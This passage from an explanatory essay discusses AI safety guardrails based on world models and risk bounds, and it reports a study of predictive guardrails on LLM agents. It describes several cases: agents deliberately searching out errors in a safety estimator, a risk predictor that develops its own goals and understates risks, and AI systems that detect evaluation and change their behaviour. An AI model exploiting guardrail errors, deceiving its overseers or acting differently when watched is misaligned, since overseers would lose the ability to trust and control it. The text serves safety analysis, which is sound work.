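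Finally, they reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, though explicit beliefs can still be false.

Their practical suggestions are more promising. Designers can use tight models for sensors and hardware and broader sets of models for people. They can approve a system for a limited period, which leaves less to verify, and require a new check before it continues. A monitor can look for signs that the model is wrong and, if it finds them, switch to a simple backup controller that should be safe in a wider range of conditions.

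### Agents that look for errors

Unlike a storm, a capable agent might search for the weaknesses in a safety calculation. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop a single dangerous plan proposed at random. But if an agent tries 10,000 such plans, and the errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that the guardrail approves at least one. Searching over many options also causes the optimizer's curse, but here the agent may be looking for the errors deliberately.

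If a set of models includes the true one, an exact upper bound on risk over that set never understates a plan's risk, so an agent has no underestimate to exploit. The bound can understate risk if the set omits the true model or the calculation is approximate. Bengio and colleagues ask how designers could stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimator.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by raising its safety score further. This reduces the optimization pressure on the specification. But the agent still seeks reward from its task, and the most rewarding plans may lie just inside the safety limit, as they did in the exploding bandit.

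The estimator could also become a threat if it developed goals of its own and deliberately understated risks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this danger. They would train a predictor to match a Bayesian posterior based on a fixed data set, and never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. To cause serious harm, it would then have to understate risks in many coordinated cases, or by a very large amount. They argue that such predictors are rare and that training has no direct reason to favour them. Their main theorem is

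P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but the theorem does not supply their values.

The theorem measures safety relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the real hazards. It also excludes honest mistakes and adversarial queries, so it does not protect against an agent that searches for such mistakes. The paper's guardrail uses one estimated probability of harm, whereas the 2024 bound uses the highest probability of harm among plausible theories. In the example with three theories, a perfect estimate of the posterior probability of harm would be 0.0145 even if theory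 C were true and the real risk were 0.6.

An analyst can also use a set to represent uncertainty about the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) bounds what an AI might do by considering every world model compatible with its observed behaviour. It includes even unlikely models, which it acknowledges may be a limitation.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, which weakens any inference from tests to deployment. A set built from test results may then exclude the system's behaviour in deployment.

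### Guardrails on current agents

Developers have begun to build guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, though without worst-case bounds. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these guardrails with four language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the strictest version, the guardrail checked every eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. The table compares this version with no prediction. The digital score, out of 100, measures how well the agent followed safety rules, and the household figure is the share of simulated tasks it completed with confirmed safety.

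| Model | Digital, no prediction | Digital, with guardrail | Household, no prediction | Household, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The guardrail helped every model in the digital tasks but only one in the household tasks. It used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household ones. When the guardrail's prediction was only advisory, two of the four models followed the digital safety rules less well than without the guardrail.

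In separate tests, the predictions became less reliable further into the future, and models with high overall accuracy still missed many risky cases. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit probably came from making the agent reconsider its action. Agents also broke safety rules later in the task even when the researchers had verified predictions about individual actions in a sandbox. A bound on the next action would have the same gap unless it also covered the agent's later actions.
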